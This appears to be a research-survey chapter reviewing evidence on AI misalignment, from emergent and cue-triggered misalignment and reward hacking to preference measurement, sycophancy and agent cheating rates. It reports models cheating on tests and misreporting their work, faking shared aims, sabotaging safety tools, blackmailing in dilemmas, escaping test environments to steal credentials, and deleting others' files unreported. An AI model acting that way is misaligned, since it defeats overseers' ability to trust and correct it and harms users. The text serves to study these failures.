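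### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Early results suggested that the damage was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. The researchers warned that these results didn't mean light training could fix every kind of misalignment.

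Later results make the repair look less complete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples reversed the effect, but then traced most of the reversal to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect was sensitive to such superficial details. Li and colleagues found something similar when they changed the format of training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

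Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its bad training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

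Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the model was told to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure. Some misbehaviour also remained when the bad training was followed by 10,000 examples of good conversation.

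GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version, which served as a control, did become misaligned when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. The original finding still holds for ordinary questions, so the reason given for the insecure code does matter. But the teaching explanation seems partly to have confined the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

These results closely match the if-else form of mixed goals. They also show that a clean test result can prove little, because a developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing trips.

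### Cheating that spreads

Developers of commercial models sometimes reward cheating by accident. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how this affects a model. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through invented documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming environments, where those cheats worked.

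The model learned to cheat, then misbehaved more seriously on tests unrelated to the rewards. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sometimes sabotaged safety work. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

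When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the harm came much more from what cheating implied about the model's character than from the cheating itself. Tan and colleagues tested the same technique. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave misbehaviour that appears when a cue is present, although less of it when the training resembled Anthropic's. Their experiments used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning.

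Other groups have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. For comparison, they gave models the same training with the loopholes closed. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The worst model misbehaved 14.8% of the time on average across six tests, and much of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 71% of the time. One large model became less misaligned than its comparison model. In another case, the comparison model drifted slightly towards misalignment, so some of the apparent harm was not caused by cheating.

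In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

The largest experiment so far points to a narrower kind of spread. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that it could cheat. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. Yet the model appeared well aligned when no obvious grader was present or when misbehaving could not earn a reward. The researchers found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task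 at hand.

The two Anthropic studies therefore point to different conclusions about what models learn from cheating. In the first, the model seemed to become generally hostile, while in the second it seemed to acquire a strong but limited desire for high scores. The models, environments and amount of training all differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. A limited desire for high scores is less alarming than general hostility, but the second result may be more worrying for testing, because normal alignment tests barely detected anything wrong.

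### Training on reasons

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow task, good behaviour might spread as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly on two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three types of dilemma.

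The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI does the right thing. This helped surprisingly little until the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. A very different dataset worked at least as well with far less text. Its examples show a user, rather than the AI, facing a dilemma and asking for advice, and the AI giving a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

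| Further training | Text, in tokens (word pieces) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting of answers | 3 million | 19% |

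More importantly, training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in a separate, automated audit of the model's behaviour in other situations. The model trained on ethical advice did best in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues point to the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

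The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories concerned blackmail. In a smaller, similar experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The last row of the table makes it less clear why the advice worked. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the switch from acting to advising, and the two main datasets differed in both. Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audit. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its environments reward cheating.

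In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) first trained two models on different sets of documents, each discussing a different description of how the model should behave. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of good behaviour. The two could still end up with different values, so an observer who saw only the fine-tuning examples could not have told which values a model would adopt.

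Training on the test-like dilemmas did not improve behaviour elsewhere, which suggests an uncomfortable asymmetry, since harmful training sometimes spreads unintentionally but developers sometimes cannot get good training to spread. However, nobody has compared the two under matched conditions, and researchers are more likely to write papers about harmful training that spreads surprisingly than about harmful training that does not spread.

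### Goals, habits or played characters

All of these experiments produced systems that behaved well in some situations and badly in others. It is less clear whether these systems have mixed goals. A goal in CeSIA's sense must be evident consistently across situations, and most tests of emergent misalignment cover only single answers. If a model praises tyranny in one reply, that does not establish that it would act to bring tyranny about.

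The variation between answers is also hard to reconcile with a fixed set of goals. Dubiński and colleagues asked each question 100 times, and one about a fishing trip usually got a harmless reply but occasionally a malicious one. A system that weighed two goals against each other would normally make the same choice each time, and so would one whose goal depended on the situation. A model that sometimes slips into a different character would behave much as this one did. The evidence from persona features also supports this explanation, as does Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

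Habit explains some of the rest. This fits the findings that bad behaviour is most common on prompts similar to the training examples and that the format of an answer can trigger it.

The model that Qi and colleagues trained is the best candidate for having a real goal. It took long series of steps towards a high score, found new ways around obstacles, and did so in simulations unlike its training tasks. But it seems to have pursued this goal only when there was something to score, and a model that was good at cheating but had no further goals would have acted the same way.

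Whether a superintelligence is playing a harmful character, following a habit of satisfying graders, or pursuing a stable harmful goal may matter less than it first appears. A system that plays a character well enough for long enough does whatever a system with that character's goals would do, and a habit of satisfying graders could be disastrous in a system able to take control of them. But the three would respond to different remedies. Developers could hope to suppress a character by strengthening a better one, and to break a habit by retraining the model in each context where the habit appears, while a system with a stable harmful goal would have a reason to hide it from them. One way to tell the three apart is to measure whether a model's choices form a consistent set of preferences, rather than looking only at single misdeeds.

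## Experiments that measure which values models hold

If an ordinary trained model's choices fit together, the pattern shows what the model seems to value, including things its developers never intended.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. These ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

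They then assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies randomly around a fixed average, μ, with variance σ². The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two averages into a probability. If the square root equals 1, gaps of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, 84% and 98%. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

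Suppose the city's AI chooses between a new clinic, a larger budget for itself and no change. It prefers the clinic to the budget 84% of the time, and the budget to no change 84% of the time. Each gap in utility is therefore 1, so if no change has a utility of 0, the budget has 1 and the clinic has 2. The AI should then prefer the clinic to no change 98% of the time. If it does, one utility function explains all three choices. If it instead prefers no change to the clinic 84% of the time, its preferences are circular. The best-fitting utility function then gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50% for every choice, instead of the observed 84%.

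In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of the sets. A fitted utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

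The fitted values included both beneficial and harmful ones. Larger models had stronger preferences against gaining power by coercion, but also against having their values changed in future. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that none of this shows that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Unequal values on lives

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

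*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The logarithm can make a modest preference look extreme. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises utility by only half a unit, and that saving one Japanese person has half a unit more utility than saving one American. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life. But with the square root still equal to 1, the model would choose to save one Japanese person over one American only 69% of the time. A large ratio may therefore reflect a strong preference about nationality or a weak response to the number of people saved.

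A second problem is that the models had no option to rate the lives as equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons on a five-point scale that included that option.

Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a tie, so an indifferent model should not appear to favour any country. GPT-4o therefore did have some leaning, but the leaning disappeared when it was allowed to call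 the lives equal. The leaning might only break ties, or the neutral answer might be a polite response that conceals a bias. Khan and colleagues tested only one model in this way, and averaged its ratings instead of fitting curves, so their result can't show which explanation is right.

The two groups also reached different conclusions about how much wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs, and the rankings barely changed. Khan and colleagues gave five models opinion-survey questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

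A larger test helps to reconcile these findings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings were very similar across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. Models reliably ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another.

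Some of the changes involved preferences that worry safety researchers. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the model's preferences had changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read.

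Results can change even when the prompt stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer, "yes", to a moral dilemma 30% of the time, but 14% of the time nine days later. These tests are consistent with the claim that models have unintended leanings between groups of people, at least in forced choices, but not with the claim that a model has a fixed exchange rate between lives.

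### Consistency in larger models

The finding that one utility function can describe a model's choices has held up well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

But predicting more choices of the same kind is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder one. If someone prefers a small medical advance to a new park, they should also prefer a bigger medical advance to the same park. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. Models almost always recognised which of two versions on a ladder was better. But in only 59.5% of cases,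 they chose each better version over the unrelated outcome at least as often as they chose the version below it.

Consistency did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, although it did rise when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Order kept without reasoning | Order kept with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
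| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small dip fails the test, but a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. Choices generally followed the ladders, so the results suggest that models have rough preferences with many local contradictions, rather than no preferences. The contradictions were concentrated in certain subjects. Among models that reasoned, the order held in 89% of cases about life and species but only 39% of cases about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

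Models' preferences about their own fate may be even less consistent. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving subjects such as shutdown, deletion and human oversight. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and subject showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The choices in those 26 weren't necessarily random, because a model might have followed a fixed rule regardless of the stakes.

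Other evidence still supports a link between capability and consistency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. These studies measure different things, so they can all be right. More capable models seem more consistent when they choose between whole tasks or outcomes, but nobody has shown that this consistency extends to fine gradations or to every setting. In the comparison of writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices varied most and the smallest model's varied least.

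### From preferences to behaviour

A preference matters more if it affects what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges who didn't know about the promise then compared the work done for high-ranked outcomes with the work done for low-ranked ones.

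The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. At least some aversions therefore seem to affect a model's effort, even though its ranking of other outcomes doesn't.

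This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a set of desires that drives everything a model does, but weaker evidence about which plan a model would choose. A superintelligence could work equally hard on every task and still do great harm if it consistently chose the wrong tasks. The preferences that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measured did guide choices of this kind. Many of these preferences, such as a liking for leisure, had no obvious source in the training objectives.

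Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They had a language model play groups of six American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and recorded how each group voted on pairs of outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the votes. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

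The experiment shows that developers can change a model's measured preferences fairly easily, and that the change extends to new comparisons. It is less clear whether the change affects the model's behaviour. In open-ended questions, the retrained model chose its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The citizens were also imaginary, so the model was trained on preferences that another model attributed to Americans.

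### When good principles clash

Even a model with only good principles must sometimes give one up for another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, picked 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. A model can't fully do this task as asked and also give sound business advice.

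The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how far each answer favoured either value. In more than 220,000 cases at least two models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most models diverged widely. The requests were designed to be difficult and many pushed the model towards one side, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

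Disagreement between models often pointed to a fault in the developers' instructions. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave, and Zhang and colleagues used three AI judges to check five OpenAI models against it. The judges faulted all five models in 0.7% of the cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Some of these high-disagreement cases had no fully correct answer. If a request might serve either research or an attack, helping breaks the specification's safety rules, while refusing breaks its instruction to assume good intentions. The judges agreed only moderately about what the specification required.

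Models from different developers filled such gaps differently. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok efficiency. Many of the differences are harmless. For instance, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer means of self-defence. The more serious concern is that the balance between two good principles may depend on accidents of training. The city's AI could value both privacy and public health because its designers asked for both, and then open everyone's medical records during an epidemic because nobody had decided which should take priority.

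Researchers have also found that a clash can lead a model to act deceptively to protect a value it learned in training.

### Steady pursuit or erratic failure

All of this leaves open whether a more capable system would pursue its harmful goals steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

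Bias is the consistent part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the spread of the model's answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 units, and three AIs each prescribe it many times. If an AI prescribes two different doses, it prescribes each half the time.

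| Doses given | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 or 18 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The first AI behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the second behaves as if it had the right goal but poor control over its actions. Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this calculation to multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually asked each model every question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best systems.

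The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this result, although harder questions do take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer half was much more erratic, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

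Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) shrank faster than variance (random error), so the networks' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

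Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a harmful goal consistently. This would be partly reassuring, because taking control of a society would require a long series of actions that all served the same end, and an erratic system would probably spoil its own plan. But it could still do great damage where one bad action was enough, for example in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

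There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this conclusion. The random share of error can rise while random and systematic errors both shrink, so a larger share doesn't mean more random behaviour. Wrong exam answers are also weak evidence about a model's goals. And erratic systems are bad at long, useful projects too, so developers have a strong commercial reason to make them steadier. Averaging several attempts at the same question already does this for single answers. When the researchers tried it, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder with actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

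The calculation also treats some mixed goals as consistent. If the city's AI always hid outbreaks in the weeks before the annual figures came out, its errors in those weeks would be entirely bias, even though it behaved well for the rest of the year. If a model instead occasionally adopted a malicious persona, as some models with emergent misalignment seem to do, its errors would be mostly variance.

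Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limitation themselves. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. When developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should get closer to what they rewarded, but the gap between that and what they wanted will remain. The researchers worry that this consistent error would then account for most of the model's error. An AI trained to reduce recorded illness might at first lose some records and treat some patients almost haphazardly. As it became more capable, it would lower the recorded number every time, whether or not anyone was healthier.

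## Evidence from deployed systems and expert surveys

Products that millions of people use already make consistent errors because their developers rewarded the wrong thing. Harm comes from a system's objective when the system does well at what its developers reward and people end up worse off as a result. Other harms have different causes. If a chatbot confuses two drugs and recommends the wrong dose, it has made a mistake that a more capable model would make less often. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with a weapon, the harm comes from the criminal's aim.

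### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Social media companies often rank posts by how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. These reactions are a proxy for what people want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how good a proxy they are.

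In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, while hiding them from view. At the same time the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. The comparison matters because people choose whom to follow. If the algorithm's tweets were angrier only because people followed angry accounts, the newest tweets from those accounts would be just as angry.

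The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the newest tweets. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
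| User's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly better and felt a little happier after reading them. But the political tweets it chose were much angrier, and users wanted to see them less. The algorithm still succeeded by Twitter's measure, because internal experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform. Similarly, the recommendation system in the theory of omitted values increased what its designers measured at the expense of things they didn't measure.

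A better proxy would fix only part of this. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated and picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop came from leaving out tweets by the user's opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want therefore reduced their exposure to people they disagree with, which is also valuable. Another version, which broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan attacks, did better at both reducing hostility and including opponents' tweets.

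The audit compared tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether the effects last. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Other researchers studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other political side. But those experiments would have missed slower changes in what people write. If angry posts spread further, people may learn to write more of them, which changes what everybody sees, however a company ranks the posts.

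### A chatbot trained to please

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company wrote that it had designed ChatGPT to be useful and supportive, and that these qualities "can have unintended side effects".

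OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause more fully. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

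A small change in the weights given to quality and approval can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for approval, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though both signals measure something good and nobody has rewarded flattery as such.

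OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem, partly because one of them had the same flaw as the reward. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automatic tests were also good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

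This is a fairly clear case of a faulty objective, because the model's training had rewarded flattery that users had not asked for. The exact cause is less certain, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also seems to have made the flattery worse.

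### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when its measurements looked good. In September 2026 it held back a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed that safety concerns were the reason (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

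Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These faults were serious for a model that would work with little supervision. Developers can therefore build a model that is better at useful work than its predecessor and still has tendencies they consider too harmful to release. The cancellation also shows that a developer's own tests can catch such tendencies, at least when the model doesn't hide them well.

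### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published independent measurements of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. On this test, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

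The tracker's figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash also appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
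| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, so training capable agents evidently does not have to produce frequent cheating. The rates also vary almost eightfold among three Google DeepMind models. Even the worst of these models completed many runs honestly, so the table roughly shows how helpful and harmful tendencies mix in commercial products.

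Gray Swan tests misuse separately. In one such test, a hostile user gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and obtains help with chemical weapons in 1.4% of single attempts. That figure reflects the strength of the safeguards. The cheating rate comes closer to measuring what training has taught a model to pursue, because the user in those scenarios wants an ordinary job done properly.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a series of cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor searched the records for such actions and may have missed some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. A rate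 from one set of scenarios doesn't necessarily apply to another.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When the testers asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. This behaviour looks like that of a system that understands a value but gives it too little weight, since ignorance of the rules can't explain it.

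In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models had (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Progress from one model to the next is therefore not steady, even within one company.

Agents also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most of them copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The cheating rate of single agents may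 therefore poorly predict how often agents cheat when a company runs hundreds of them together.

Measuring how often AI agents cheat is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats, and so plants known loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

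### Incidents outside the laboratory

Records of real use are more relevant but harder to interpret. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, a criterion that excludes simple errors. In 25 of these cases, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to conceal its actions or avoid detection.

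A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 reports that users posted publicly. Nobody has verified the events. A language model sorted the reports, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, where an agent does more than its user wanted, and only 6.0% as reward hacking. It rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of reports and as severe, meaning critical or irreversible, in 3.4%.

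These counts can't give a rate, because no one knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went smoothly. The labels mix different causes, too. An overeager agent may have learned to value finishing the job over staying within its instructions, or it may have misunderstood the user. Telling these apart would require repeating the task with clearer instructions, which should clear up a misunderstanding but wouldn't stop an agent with the wrong priorities from overstepping.

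### From products to a superintelligence

Even a complete record of a system's behaviour would leave its final goals uncertain. The agent that deleted the shared file might value high scores for their own sake, want to finish quickly, or only have a habit of deleting files to clear space without checking who needs them.

Behaviour in current products is also weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. The city's AI would seem devoted to health until it could gain a great deal of control at once, and users of coding tools don't give models that opportunity. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, but for a related reason he worries about models trained on long-term tasks. A cheating rate of 0.8% is encouraging for today's work, but it comes from scenarios in which an agent could gain little by waiting.

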